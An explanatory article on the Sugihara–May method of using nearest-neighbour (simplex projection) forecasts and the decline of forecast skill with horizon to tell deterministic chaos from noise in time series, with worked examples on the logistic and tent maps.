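# Telling chaos from measurement error by nonlinear forecasting: the Sugihara and May method

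## The question the test answers and the ideas it needs

The Sugihara–May method forecasts an irregular time series from its own past and uses the success or failure of those forecasts as evidence about where the irregularity comes from. An irregular time series is a run of measurements, taken at regular intervals, that rises and falls without an obvious pattern. The theoretical ecologists George Sugihara and Robert May published the method in *Nature* in 1990, under the title "Nonlinear forecasting as a way of distinguishing chaos from measurement error in time series", and tried it on records of measles, chickenpox and marine phytoplankton.

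Suppose a health office counts measles cases every month for twenty years and the counts vary irregularly. One possible explanation is that this month's numbers of infected and still-susceptible children determine next month's through a simple rule that produces irregular output. Another is that the epidemic follows a regular yearly cycle but clinics report cases inaccurately. A third is that chance events, such as unusual weather, keep disrupting the epidemic.

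The explanations differ in how well the series can be forecast. If a simple rule produces it, forecasts can be accurate for the next few months but will fail further out, whatever the method. If it is a badly reported cycle, a forecast for next March is about as good as one for next month, and better counting improves both. If random shocks drive it, a forecaster can use only averages, odds and any persistence in the shocks. Hastings, Hom and colleagues (1993), reviewing the evidence on animal populations and epidemics in *Chaos in Ecology*, point out that people can manage a population over short periods if deterministic factors drive it and they understand those factors, but that management is much harder if outside shocks drive it. They also warn that looking at a graph of the series is not a reliable way to decide between the explanations.

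### Deterministic chaos and the logistic map

Deterministic chaos is bounded, irregular behaviour that a fixed rule produces, and in which tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially on average. The standard example is the logistic map,

x(t+1) = a·x(t)·(1 − x(t)).

Here x is the size of a population on a scale from 0 to 1, and a sets how fast it grows. A small population multiplies by nearly a at each step, while the factor (1 − x) limits the growth of a large one. For a between 1 and 3, the population settles at a constant level. Above 3, it cycles through two values, then four, then eight as a increases, and beyond about 3.57 most values of a give no repeating pattern. At a = 4, the population values range irregularly over the whole interval from 0 to 1.

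According to May's *Necessity and Chance*, the printed outline of a 1994 lecture, the output at a = 4 looks so disorderly that Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann used it in 1948 to generate random numbers on a computer. Conventional linear tests cannot tell these numbers, suitably transformed, from white noise, a random series whose values are uncorrelated with one another. The next value, x(t+1), plotted against x(t), forms a parabola that rises up to x = 0.5 and falls after it. The series spends equal time on both sides, so the positive correlation on the left cancels the negative correlation on the right. A linear test therefore detects no relation between successive values, even though each value exactly determines the next.

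Even knowing the exact relation does not allow long forecasts. In *Statistics, Probability and Chaos*, Berliner (1992) ran the map at a = 4 from several neighbouring starting points, including 0.31 and 0.32, which differ by 1% of the range. The first seven steps from these two points are as follows.

| Step | From 0.31 | From 0.32 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3100 | 0.3200 | 0.0100 |
| 1 | 0.8556 | 0.8704 | 0.0148 |
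| 2 | 0.4942 | 0.4512 | 0.0430 |
| 3 | 0.9999 | 0.9905 | 0.0094 |
| 4 | 0.0005 | 0.0377 | 0.0372 |
| 5 | 0.0022 | 0.1452 | 0.1430 |
| 6 | 0.0086 | 0.4964 | 0.4878 |
| 7 | 0.0341 | 0.9999 | 0.9658 |

By the seventh step, one population is close to zero and the other is close to its maximum. But the gap between them shrinks to less than a quarter of its size between steps 2 and 3, so any measure of its growth has to be an average.

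### How fast errors grow

That average is the Lyapunov exponent, λ. For a rule x(t+1) = F(x(t)), take two starting values a small distance ε apart. After one step their distance is roughly ε times the slope of F at that point, ignoring the sign. After T steps it is ε times the product of the T slopes met along the way. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which leads to the definition

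λ = average of ln|dF/dx| along the trajectory,

and to an error after T steps of about ε·exp(λT). If λ is positive, neighbouring trajectories separate and the system is chaotic. If λ is negative, they draw together and the initial error dies away. A system with several variables has as many exponents as variables, and Hastings and colleagues count it as chaotic if at least one of them is positive.

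For the logistic map at a = 4, the slope is 4(1 − 2x). Its size is close to 4 near the ends of the interval and zero in the middle, which is why the gap in the table shrank after both series passed near 0.5. The average can be worked out exactly by writing x as sin²(θ) for some angle θ. The next value is then 4·sin²(θ)·cos²(θ) = sin²(2θ). Each step doubles the angle, so a small error in the angle doubles too, and λ = ln 2, or about 0.693 per step. Averaging ln|4(1 − 2x)| over the long-run distribution of x, whose density May gives as proportional to 1/√(x(1 − x)), gives the same number.

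The exponent sets a limit on forecasting. With the range of the series as the unit of length, a forecast is worthless once the error has grown to about 1. Setting ε·exp(λT) equal to 1 and solving for T gives the horizon

T = ln(1/ε)/λ.

For λ = ln 2 and an initial error of 1% of the range, T = ln(100)/ln 2 = 4.605/0.693, or about 6.6 steps, which agrees well with the table. Cutting the initial error a hundredfold, to 0.01% of the range, only doubles the horizon, to 13.3 steps. Berliner also started the map from 0.310001, an error of one part in a million, for which the formula gives about 20 steps. After the early steps, that series predicted the one from 0.31 no better than the series from 0.32 had.

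The horizon is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. It uses the long-run average slope in place of the slopes actually encountered, a step that May concedes is "rather cavalier", and some stretches of a chaotic series can be much easier to predict than others. It also assumes that the forecaster knows the rule. Someone who has to learn the rule from data makes a new error at each step, and the system magnifies these errors too. *Flow map learning in nonlinear vector autoregressive models* (2026) combines the initial error and the learning error in one bound. If each step multiplies an error by L, the total after n steps is at most about Lⁿ times the initial error, plus the learning error times (1 + L + … + Lⁿ⁻¹). With L = 2, as in the logistic map, a learning error of 1% per step adds almost as much to this total as a 1% error in the starting value. Sugihara and May's method is subject to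 learning error because it starts with no equations and relies entirely on the record.

### Three kinds of noise

Real records contain randomness, and its effect on a forecast depends on where it enters.

*Measurement error* arises when someone observes the system, and it does not affect what the system does next. Suppose 100 children have measles this month but the clinics report 90. Next month's epidemic still grows from the true 100. *Dynamic noise* changes the system itself, so it does affect what happens next. Suppose a teachers' strike keeps children at home, and only 90 catch measles instead of 100. Next month's epidemic then grows from 90. The recorded figure is 90 in both cases, so we cannot tell from that figure alone which kind of noise produced it.

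Ellner, Gallant and Theiler, in *Detecting nonlinearity and chaos in epidemic data*, give strikes and weather as examples of dynamic noise. They distinguish it from measurement error by its effect on the attractor, the set of states into which a system settles in the long run. They liken measurement error to viewing a simple attractor "through fogged-up glasses". Dynamic noise changes the attractor itself, so that it no longer has a small number of dimensions.

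*Autocorrelated noise*, also called coloured noise, consists of random fluctuations whose successive values resemble each other. For example, each value might be 0.9 times the previous one plus a fresh random draw. After a value of 10, the best guess is 9 for the next value, 8.1 for the one after that, and about 3.5 for the tenth. The present value therefore becomes less useful for prediction the further ahead one forecasts, although no chaotic rule is at work. Autocorrelated noise is defined by its pattern over time, not by where it enters, so it can overlap with other kinds of noise. This example is also a simple linear system under dynamic noise.

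The title of the 1990 paper names only one of the three, measurement error, though the abstract also uses the broader term environmental noise. The restriction matters because the other two can look like chaos. Under dynamic noise, shocks accumulate over the forecast period, so long-range forecasts do worse than short-range ones, as they do under chaos. Ellner and colleagues conclude that the method generally cannot tell dynamic noise from chaos. *Nonlinear prediction as a way of distinguishing chaos from random fractal sequences* (Tsonis and Elsner, 1992) raises the same difficulty for autocorrelated noise.

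Chaos and dynamic noise can also occur together, and many ecologists think they usually do in nature. The Lyapunov exponent still has a meaning in this case. It describes whether two copies of the system that start slightly apart and receive exactly the same sequence of shocks would separate. Hastings and colleagues call a system with a positive exponent a "noise amplifier", because the effect of each disturbance compounds, and one with a negative exponent a "noise muffler".

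### From weather analogues to the 1990 test

The idea of forecasting from similar past states came to Sugihara and May from meteorology. In 1969 Edward Lorenz searched five years of twice-daily weather data for the Northern Hemisphere, looking for pairs of dates on which the atmosphere had been in nearly the same state. The faster two such "analogues" drift apart, the harder the weather is to predict. He found "numerous mediocre analogues but no truly good ones". Each state consisted of the heights of three pressure surfaces at about 1,000 grid points, and the five years of data contained only about 3,650 states. A system with so many variables rarely returns close to an earlier state. Good analogues are more likely in a low-dimensional system, which can be described with only a few variables.

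Physicists then found a way to look for such systems in data. Bradley and Kantz (2015), in *Nonlinear time-series analysis revisited*, trace it to two papers of 1980 and 1981, which showed that a list of lagged values of one measured variable (a delay vector) can represent the state of the whole system. Researchers could use these vectors to estimate the dimension of an attractor. They usually calculated the fraction of pairs of vectors closer together than a distance r. If that fraction grows in proportion to r raised to the power D, then D is the estimated dimension. Many researchers took a small, fractional D as a sign of chaos. Nicolis and Nicolis (1984) applied the theory to climate, using a deep-sea core's isotope record of the past million years, and reported a low-dimensional attractor. Peter Grassberger, who helped invent the dimension estimate, objected two years later that the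 record had far too few points.

Estimating an attractor's dimension generally required a long series. Bradley and Kantz cite one suggested minimum of 42 to the power D, where D is the dimension, which gives 1,764 points for dimension 2 and about 74,000 for dimension 3. Others set lower minimums. Hastings and colleagues report that several hundred observations may be enough in practice, but they also say that the longer ecological series of the time had around 50 points or fewer. A low estimate was also weak evidence that the dynamics were low-dimensional. In *Distinguishing between low-dimensional dynamics and randomness in measured time series*, Provenzale, Smith and colleagues (1992) generated 4,000 points of autocorrelated noise and obtained a dimension of about 2.5, even though no low-dimensional process had produced the series.

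The obvious alternative was to estimate the Lyapunov exponent directly. In *Determining Lyapunov exponents from a time series*, Wolf et al. (1985) found stretches of a record that come close together and followed them as they separated. Their results, too, depended on the quantity and quality of the data. Dynamic noise, like chaos, drives neighbouring stretches apart, so the procedure can indicate chaos where there is none.

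In *Predicting chaotic time series*, Farmer and Sidorowich (1987) turned from measuring attractors to making short-term forecasts of series already known or believed to be chaotic. They represented the state by delay vectors, as in the dimension estimates, and approximated the unknown rule locally from how similar states in the record had evolved. Their test cases included an equation with delayed feedback and laboratory data from two fluid experiments, one on heat convection and one on flow between rotating cylinders.

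Sugihara and May used forecasts of this kind to decide whether a series was chaotic. They had biological records in mind, and May later listed the obstacles to using older methods on such records: the series may be too short, the conditions behind it may drift, and sampling error or real randomness may be mixed with any chaos. For their test, they built a library of past patterns from the series and forecast other parts of it from what followed the most similar patterns. They then correlated the forecasts with the observed values, separately for one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on. If this correlation, the forecast skill, starts high and falls as the forecasts reach further ahead, the series may be low-dimensional chaos. If it stays roughly level, the series is more likely to be a regular signal with measurement error.

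## Making forecasts from similar past patterns

A person can carry out the core of the method by eye. In *Simplex projection walkthrough*, Petchey (2016) takes a chaotic series of about 100 values, hides the last one and looks at the four values before it. Petchey then finds the four earlier stretches that most resemble those values and averages the values that came immediately after each stretch. The average is close to the hidden value. Sugihara and May's procedure formalizes this with rules for matching patterns, weighting the matches and scoring the forecasts.

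### Delay vectors and Takens' theorem

The delay vector at time t is the list

(x(t), x(t−τ), x(t−2τ), …, x(t−(E−1)τ)).

The embedding dimension E is the number of values in a delay vector, and the lag τ is the number of time steps between successive values. For the monthly counts 120, 150, 210, 340 and 520, with E = 3, the latest delay vector is (520, 340, 210) if τ = 1 and (520, 210, 120) if τ = 2. Each vector is a point in a space with E axes, and two stretches of the series are similar if their points lie close together.

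The vector needs several values because a single value rarely determines the state of a system. Suppose clinics report 500 cases of measles this month. Next month's figure will be higher if it is early in the epidemic and many children are still susceptible, and lower if it is late and few are. Nobody counts the susceptible children, but last month's case count gives a good clue to how many remain, so it can stand in for the missing number. If there were 300 cases last month, the epidemic is growing, and if there were 800, it is dying out.

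The mathematician Floris Takens proved in 1981 that this substitution works in general. If a fixed rule governs the system and the delay vector contains enough lags of one variable, each vector corresponds to exactly one state. Park, Sugihara and Deyle (2026) explain in *Empirical Dynamic Modeling*, their guide to a software package for these methods, that nearby vectors also correspond to similar states. Together, the delay vectors form a bent and stretched copy of the attractor, with no tears or overlaps. Distances differ between the copy and the original, but the attractor's dimension and Lyapunov exponents are the same.

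Forecasting is possible because the delay vector determines the state, and the state determines the future. Some function must therefore map the delay vector to x(t+Tp), the value Tp steps ahead. The theorem does not supply that function, so the forecaster has to estimate it from the library of past vectors.

"Enough lags" means E > 2d. According to Bradley and Kantz, d in the original theorem is the dimension of the underlying dynamics, and later work replaced it with the dimension of the attractor, which can be much smaller. Lecture slides from Carnegie Mellon University relate this condition to the Whitney embedding theorem, an older result that any curved space of d dimensions fits into an ordinary space of 2d + 1 dimensions. Two d-dimensional pieces in a space of E dimensions typically meet in a set of dimension 2d − E. For example, two curves typically cross at isolated points on a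 sheet of paper (d = 1, E = 2) but miss each other in a room (d = 1, E = 3). At a crossing, one delay vector would have two different futures. Crossings typically disappear when E exceeds 2d. A smaller E is sometimes enough, as in the logistic map, where E = 1 works because x(t) is already the whole state.

The guarantee holds only for an infinitely long, noise-free series from a single unchanging system, and real records meet none of these conditions. A single noisy value corrupts E delay vectors. If the system's rule changes during the record, the vectors mix different attractors in what Bradley and Kantz call a "topological stew". The theorem also requires evenly spaced measurements, and filling gaps by interpolation mixes artificial dynamics with the real ones.

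The measured quantity must also vary smoothly with the state. Smith (1993), in *Does a Meeting in Santa Fe Imply Chaos?*, analysed a laser's light intensity, recorded as whole numbers from 0 to 255, in which growing oscillations suddenly collapse and start again. The readings tended to reach the upper limit of 255 just when the oscillations collapsed, so different states gave the same reading when it mattered most to tell them apart.

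The theorem gives a reason to try delay vectors on a few hundred monthly counts, but it does not guarantee the result. In practice, forecasting also has less strict requirements than reconstructing the geometry. Bradley and Kantz report that vectors with too few lags can forecast as well as a full reconstruction, or better, particularly when the data are noisy. They also point out that the approach works for some random processes. If the probabilities of the next value depend only on the present state, the values that followed similar states are a sample from those probabilities, and their average is a sensible forecast. Good forecasts from neighbours are therefore not enough to show that a series is deterministic.

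### Choosing the embedding dimension and the lag

If E is too small, different states share a delay vector and the forecast mixes their futures. If E is too large, each vector contains more noise and more old values that no longer matter. If the lag τ is very small, the values in a vector are almost equal, so all the vectors lie near a diagonal line, and measurement error can hide their small departures from it. If τ is very large in a chaotic system, the oldest values have little connection with the newest. Particular lags can also fail, as in a purely annual cycle recorded monthly, where τ = 12 gives a vector of E identical numbers.

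One tradition chooses τ and E by studying the geometry of the data before making any forecast. In the usual sequence, as Bradley and Kantz describe it, the analyst first sets τ to the smallest lag at which values that far apart are roughly independent, for example where their correlation first reaches zero. The analyst then raises E until the geometry stops changing. One way to check is to look for "false neighbours", points that are close together when the vector has E values but move apart when it gains another. Another is to estimate the attractor's dimension at each E and see when the estimate stops changing. All these methods require judgement, and Bradley and Kantz warn that they break down when the series is short or noisy.

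Sugihara and May treated the embedding dimension E and the lag τ as adjustable settings, trying different values and keeping those that gave the highest forecast skill ρ. May contrasts this with methods based on dimension estimates, which try to infer E directly. For monthly measles cases in England and Wales, the best settings were E = 8 and τ = 2, so each vector reached back 14 months. Choosing settings by forecast skill suits short records because it only requires comparing how well different vectors forecast. However, an E chosen this way doesn't measure the number of variables in the system.

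Park and colleagues illustrate the choice with the tent map, a chaotic rule that doubles x if x is below 1/2 and otherwise gives 2(1 − x). Their data are the changes from one step to the next. They built a library from 100 values, forecast 300 later ones a single step ahead, and obtained these results:

| E | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.58 |

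Forecast skill is highest at E = 2. Under the rule just given, one change does not identify the state, because x rises by 0.3 from both 0.3 and about 0.567. The previous change shows which of these was the starting value. Further values are unnecessary, and they spread the same 100 library vectors over a larger space, so the nearest ones are less similar to the target. The theorem's condition would call for E = 3 for the tent map, which has one variable. Park and colleagues accordingly treat the best E as a practical setting that also depends on noise and the length of the series.

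*Review on Causality Detection Based on Empirical Dynamic Modeling* (Cao and Qu, 2023) reports that researchers usually set the lag τ to 1 unless the measurements are very closely spaced. There may be no single best value. When Smith forecast the laser record from vectors of four values, τ = 4 worked better for small, regular oscillations and τ = 1 for large, irregular ones. Choosing the lag according to the region of the attractor gave better forecasts than using either lag throughout.

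Choosing settings by forecast skill risks what Bradley and Kantz describe as fooling oneself by over-optimizing a predictor to the given data. Suppose a forecaster tries 20 combinations of E and τ on 40 test points of pure noise. Noise is unpredictable, so the true ρ is zero, but each estimate scatters around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√40, or 0.16. If the 20 estimates were independent, the largest would average about 0.3. In practice they are related, which lowers the figure somewhat.

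In a test for chaos, this error is worse than a general exaggeration of skill. A forecaster who picks the settings with the best one-step skill benefits from luck at one step, but not necessarily at two or three. Skill then starts high and falls as Tp increases, as expected from chaos, even if the series is noise. Choosing E and τ on one part of the series and measuring ρ on another avoids this problem. Park and colleagues use the same 300 tent-map values for both purposes. This makes little difference with so many values and a ρ of 0.96, but with a few dozen annual observations it could determine whether the series appears chaotic.

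### Keeping the library apart from the test data

The library must not contain the value the forecaster is trying to predict. If it includes the target's own delay vector, that vector is the closest match, at distance zero, and the value that followed it is the one to be predicted.

May describes how Sugihara and colleagues, in their work on measles, separated the library of past patterns from the points they forecast. They built the library from the first half of the series and forecast the second half, then did the reverse. In another version, they used the whole series as the library but removed the five years around each target before forecasting it.

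Splitting the series in half and forecasting the second half from the first is the strictest arrangement. It imitates real forecasting, because only the past is available, but it halves the library. Removing a window around each target point keeps most of the library and allows a forecast for every point, though the forecasts then use events that came after the target. That is legitimate in a test for chaos, which aims to find out whether the same rule holds throughout the record.

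Comparing the arrangements also checks that assumption. If the conditions behind the epidemics had changed over the years, patterns from one half of the data should forecast the other half poorly, while a library drawn from both halves should do better. The measles results were much the same under all the arrangements, which May takes as encouragement that changing conditions were not a problem.

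A narrower option, called "leave-one-out", is to remove only the target's own vector. Storch, Glaser and colleagues (2017) did this in *Stock assessment and end-to-end ecosystem models alter dynamics of fisheries data* for records of Californian fish catches and larvae, many of them only about 60 years long. This preserves almost the whole library, but it can make forecasts of a slowly changing series look better than they should. With τ = 1, the delay vector at t+1 shares all but one of its values with the vector at t, so it is likely to be among the nearest neighbours. The value that followed it, x(t+2), is close to the target x(t+1) simply because the series changes slowly. The forecast looks good even though it relies on information from after the target rather than on a recurring pattern. Storch and colleagues reduced this problem by analysing year-to-year changes.

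A more direct solution is to exclude neighbours from a window of time around the target. Abdul-Hamid and Chen (2026), in *System Level Analysis and Management of Orbital Debris Using Empirical Dynamic Modeling*, forecast yearly counts of debris in low Earth orbit from 1960 to 2022. They excluded neighbours within E·τ time steps of the target, or four years for their E = 4 and τ = 1. This prevents the vectors from sharing values, but a slow fluctuation can last longer than the window. The five years used in the measles work were more cautious, covering about two and a half of the roughly two-year epidemic cycles.

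Even a correctly separated library can forecast only the kinds of event it contains. Smith's library of 1,000 laser measurements included only two collapses. When Smith extended the series beyond the library, a forecast that copied the single nearest neighbour produced the next collapse two cycles late. A more elaborate method, which fitted a smooth curve to nearby points, produced no collapse, partly because the two examples had little influence among so many ordinary oscillations.

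### Simplex projection

Once the forecaster has fixed E, τ and the library, each forecast takes four steps.

1. Form the delay vector for the present time t.
2. Measure its distance to every vector in the library and keep the E+1 nearest.
3. Look up the value that came Tp steps after each of these neighbours.
4. Average those values, giving closer neighbours more weight.

The name "simplex projection" comes from the number of neighbours. A simplex is the simplest shape that can enclose a point in a given number of dimensions, such as a triangle in two or a tetrahedron in three. In E dimensions it has E+1 corners. The method uses the neighbours as corners, follows them forward in time and places the forecast among them. In May's description, the forecaster may look for the smallest simplex that surrounds the target. Current software, including that of Park and colleagues, takes the E+1 nearest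 vectors by default, and these may all lie on one side of the target.

May leaves the exact form of the weights open, beyond saying that they fall off exponentially or in some similar way. Abdul-Hamid and Chen use a common version. If neighbour i lies at distance dᵢ and the nearest neighbour at distance d_min, then

wᵢ = exp(−dᵢ/d_min),

forecast = (sum of wᵢ × the value that followed neighbour i) / (sum of wᵢ).

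Suppose E = 2 and τ = 1, and the two latest values are 0.500 and 0.300. The forecaster needs three neighbours and finds these in the library.

| Neighbour | Distance | exp(−d/d_min) | Share of weight | Value one step later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.512, 0.316) | 0.02 | 0.368 | 0.665 | 0.80 |
| (0.468, 0.324) | 0.04 | 0.135 | 0.245 | 0.74 |
| (0.536, 0.252) | 0.06 | 0.050 | 0.090 | 0.90 |

The distances are ordinary straight-line ones. For the nearest neighbour, the differences are 0.012 and 0.016, and √(0.012² + 0.016²) = 0.02. The unscaled weights add up to 0.553, and dividing each by this total gives the shares. The forecast is

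0.665 × 0.80 + 0.245 × 0.74 + 0.090 × 0.90 = 0.794.

A plain average of the three later values would be 0.813. The weighted forecast is lower because the most distant neighbour, whose later value was 0.90, has only 9% of the weight.

To forecast two steps ahead, the forecaster keeps the same neighbours and weights but looks up their values one step later. If these are 0.64, 0.77 and 0.36, the forecast is 0.647. The three values now span 0.41, compared with 0.16 at one step. As the neighbours' paths separate, their average predicts the target's value less reliably.

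Dividing by d_min makes the weights depend only on relative distances, so recording cases in thousands instead of single cases does not change them. The drawback is that a nearest neighbour much closer than the others gets most of the weight, even if it is a poor match. An exact match (d_min = 0) needs a separate rule to avoid division by zero. Exact matches can easily occur in records of small whole numbers.

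The forecast is an average, so it always lies between the lowest and highest of the neighbours' later values and can never exceed the largest value in the library. The method will therefore underestimate a record epidemic and lag behind a population that keeps growing.

### Measuring forecast skill

For predicted values p and observed values o, taken over all the targets in the test data, the forecast skill is

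ρ = Σ(p − p̄)(o − ō) / √[Σ(p − p̄)² · Σ(o − ō)²],

where p̄ and ō are the averages of the predictions and observations. It is 1 if the points of a graph of predictions against observations lie on a rising straight line, and about 0 if the two are unrelated. In the tent-map example of Park and colleagues, with E = 2, it is 0.96 at one step, 0.68 at three and 0.12 at six.

Correlation has no units, so it can be used to compare the accuracy of forecasts for measles cases and plankton counts. But it is unaffected when every forecast is off by the same amount or the same factor. If the observed values are 10, 20, 30 and 40, forecasts of 15, 25, 35 and 45 are all 5 too high, and forecasts of 5, 10, 15 and 20 are all half what they should be, but both sets have ρ = 1.

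The root-mean-square error (RMSE) does register these faults. It is the square root of the average squared difference between forecast and observation, and it comes to 5 for the forecasts that are too high and 13.7 for those that are too small. The two measures are related by

RMSE² = (p̄ − ō)² + (s_p − s_o)² + 2·s_p·s_o·(1 − ρ),

where s_p and s_o are the standard deviations of the predictions and observations. The first term is the bias, the second is the mismatch in the size of the fluctuations, and only the third depends on ρ. A rise in the average number of cases between the library period and the test period, for instance, can leave ρ high while RMSE grows.

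RMSE can also show when simplex projection does worse than always forecasting the long-run average of the series. At a long horizon, the neighbours' later values may be unrelated to the target. With the weights in the worked example, the variance of their weighted average is then 0.665² + 0.245² + 0.090² = 0.51 times the variance of the series. The mean squared error is 1 + 0.51 = 1.51 times the variance of the series, so the RMSE is 1.23 standard deviations. Always forecasting the long-run average would give an RMSE of 1 standard deviation. A ρ of zero shows that the forecasts carry no information, but not that they are worse than this constant forecast.

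A single measure of error can also hide how the errors are distributed. Smith points out that a few very bad forecasts can distort an average error, and instead plots the share of forecasts that fall within each size of error. For the laser record, a set of forecasts based on τ = 1 had more very small errors and more very large ones than a set based on τ = 4. An average would have ranked one set above the other without showing that each was better in different circumstances.

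A low ρ may be due to chance. Storch and colleagues used a standard formula, Fisher's z-transformation, to test whether each of their series had a ρ significantly above zero. They discarded the 22 of 49 catch records and 2 of 23 larval surveys that failed. With 60 independent forecasts, ρ has to exceed about 0.21 to pass such a test at the usual 5% level. The formula doesn't account for trying several values of E and keeping the best, so the true threshold should be somewhat higher.

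### Forecasting several steps ahead

There are two ways to forecast five steps ahead. A direct forecast finds neighbours of the present vector and looks up what followed them five steps later, as simplex projection does in the Sugihara–May test. A step-by-step forecast, which Smith calls iterative, predicts one step, adds the prediction to the series as if it were an observation, forms a new delay vector and repeats until the fifth step.

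Direct and step-by-step forecasts of a chaotic system have different weaknesses. For the tent map, the graph of x(t+1) against x(t) has two straight segments, while the graph of x(t+5) against x(t) has 2⁵ = 32, alternately rising and falling. A library of 100 values provides only about three points for each of these 32 segments, so the neighbours used in a direct forecast often lie on different segments and lead to unrelated values. A step-by-step forecast is much easier to fit because it uses only the two segments of the one-step graph. But each step adds a new error and doubles the existing ones, as with the logistic map, so this method predicts further ahead than a direct forecast only if its one-step forecasts are very accurate.

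The step-by-step method can also fail for reasons that have little to do with chaos. Smith's laser data consist of whole numbers, and the same string of readings can occur twice with different continuations. A step-by-step forecast always continues such a string in the same way, so it can end up repeating the same cycle. It also cannot get past a stretch where the series stays constant for longer than the delay vector, because every vector within that stretch is identical. A direct forecast can predict a value beyond the stretch in one step.

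Direct forecasts suit Sugihara and May's purpose because each one starts from observed values. Forecast skill at five steps therefore measures how well the present pattern, compared with those in the library, predicts the value five steps later. In a step-by-step forecast, skill would also depend on how errors from earlier steps affect later ones.

### Averages and local linear fits

Averaging is the simplest way to use the neighbours, but it ignores where they lie in relation to the target. A local linear forecast also uses their positions. In two dimensions, it fits a plane to the neighbours' later values and takes the plane's height at the target as the forecast. For the three neighbours in the worked example, this gives 0.804, compared with 0.794 for the weighted average.

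The difference comes from the weights. Reading the forecast off the plane is equivalent to giving the nearest neighbour 26% of the weight, the next 44% and the most distant 30%, so the most distant counts for more than the nearest. The weighted average of the neighbours' positions is then exactly the target's position. If the future depends smoothly on the present, this removes most of the error that comes from having neighbours mainly on one side. If the target lies outside the triangle, some weights become negative. The forecast can then be higher or lower than any value in the library, but measurement errors in the neighbours can have a much larger effect.

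A linear fit therefore usually needs more than E+1 neighbours, so that the neighbours' errors partly cancel. In a short record, this means including less similar patterns. Smith found the size of the neighbourhood crucial for small data sets, because a simple local formula no longer fits when the neighbourhood is too large, and a flexible formula fits the noise when it is too small. In Smith's trials on the low-noise laser data, local fits with curved surfaces often did better than flat ones. The Sugihara Lab's *EDM Algorithms* describes a related method, the S-map, which fits a linear formula to the whole library while giving nearby vectors more weight.

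### How neighbour forecasts compare with current methods

Forecasts from similar past patterns remain competitive for chaotic series. Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context parroting*, compared them with time-series foundation models, which are neural networks trained on very large collections of series to forecast new ones without further training. Their method, context parroting, is even simpler than simplex projection. It finds the one past stretch that best matches the latest values and copies what followed. They had noticed that Chronos, one of the foundation models, often forecast chaotic series in much the same way.

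They tested the methods on 135 simulated chaotic systems with three to six variables. Each method received 512 past values and forecast the next 300, which covered ten Lyapunov times. A Lyapunov time is 1/λ, the time in which a small error grows by a factor of about 2.7. Context parroting had lower average errors than all six foundation models tested. With very little noise, its forecasts stayed close to the true series for 2.2 Lyapunov times on average, compared with 1.7 for Chronos. With 10% noise, the figures fell to 1.0 and 0.9. Parroting also needed about a million times less computation than Chronos.

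Parroting also had the lowest average error fifty steps ahead on measurements from coupled electronic circuits and on electrocardiograms, although errors on the electrocardiograms varied widely. On a simulated turbulent flow, two of the foundation models did slightly better than parroting.

Zhang and Gilpin also tested simplex projection, and parroting outperformed it. They suggest that averaging several neighbours may make simplex projection more sensitive to the choice of embedding dimension. Averaging also has a disadvantage over long horizons, because once the neighbours have separated, their average may be a value that the system would not produce at that point, whereas a copied stretch always consists of values that followed one another in the data. When Zhang and Gilpin extended the forecasts to more than 9,000 steps and estimated the dimension of each predicted attractor, the estimates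 correlated with the true dimensions at 0.72 for parroting and 0.34 for simplex projection.

These conditions are far from those of a biological record. The simulated systems change smoothly, with 30 measurements per Lyapunov time, and most of the tests had no added noise. In a noisy series, a forecast that copies one neighbour also copies all of its measurement error. Averaging three neighbours with the weights in the worked example reduces the standard deviation of that error by about 29%, if the errors are independent. Chronos did better than parroting when the methods received fewer past values, which Zhang and Gilpin attribute partly to Chronos's ability to continue a local trend.

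A more accurate forecaster would not necessarily make a better test for chaos. A foundation model uses patterns learned from other series, so its accuracy may reflect regularities common in those series. Simplex projection forecasts only from the record under study, so its skill at each horizon depends on how consistently similar patterns in that record led to similar outcomes.

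## Reading how forecast skill changes with the horizon

The forecasts yield one value of ρ for each prediction horizon Tp, and the test is based on the shape of the curve these values form. A falling curve is usually read as a sign of low-dimensional chaos, and a level curve as a sign of measurement error. May adds that the rate of the fall gives an estimate of the Lyapunov exponent λ. In 1990 Sugihara and May tried the method on two artificial series, a tent map and a sine wave with random error added. Both series are simple enough that the expected curves can be calculated by hand, and the same calculations show where the usual reading can be wrong.

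### Why skill falls under chaos

Suppose the forecasts have the same mean and the same variance, σ², as the data. The formula that split RMSE² into a bias, a mismatch in the size of the fluctuations and a term containing ρ then keeps only the last of these. Writing MSE (mean squared error) for RMSE², this leaves MSE = 2σ²(1 − ρ), or

ρ = 1 − MSE/(2σ²).

The condition holds for a forecaster who knows the rule but starts from a slightly wrong value. The forecast is then a trajectory of the system, so in the long run it takes the same values as often as the real series does.

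The tent map spreads its values evenly between 0 and 1, which gives a variance of 1/12, and its slope is 2 in size everywhere. A starting error of 0.01 therefore doubles at each step, and after T steps the MSE is 0.01² × 4^T. Dividing by 2/12 gives

1 − ρ = 0.0006 × 4^T.

| Steps ahead | Size of error | ρ from the formula | ρ allowing for folding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.990 | 0.991 |
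| 3 | 0.08 | 0.962 | 0.964 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.846 | 0.868 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.386 | 0.556 |
| 6 | 0.64 | impossible | −0.10 |
| 7 | – | impossible | 0.09 |

The formula fails after about four steps because it lets the error grow without limit. The real map folds the interval in half, so two values on opposite sides of 1/2 can land close together at the next step. The last column includes the effect of this folding. It uses starting errors spread evenly from −0.0173 to 0.0173, which have the same mean square as an error of 0.01. Once the forecast is no longer related to the real series, ρ stays near zero.

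Forecast skill hardly changes for the first three steps and then collapses within the next three, although the error grows by the same factor at every step. A smaller starting error delays the collapse but does not make it more gradual. If the starting error is a hundred times smaller, the collapse comes 6.6 steps later.

Forecasts from a library show a less abrupt decline. In the tent map example of Park and colleagues, with E = 2, a library of 100 values and 300 forecasts, skill fell as follows:

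| Tp | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ | 0.963 | 0.843 | 0.680 | 0.457 | 0.231 | 0.119 | 0.059 | 0.017 |

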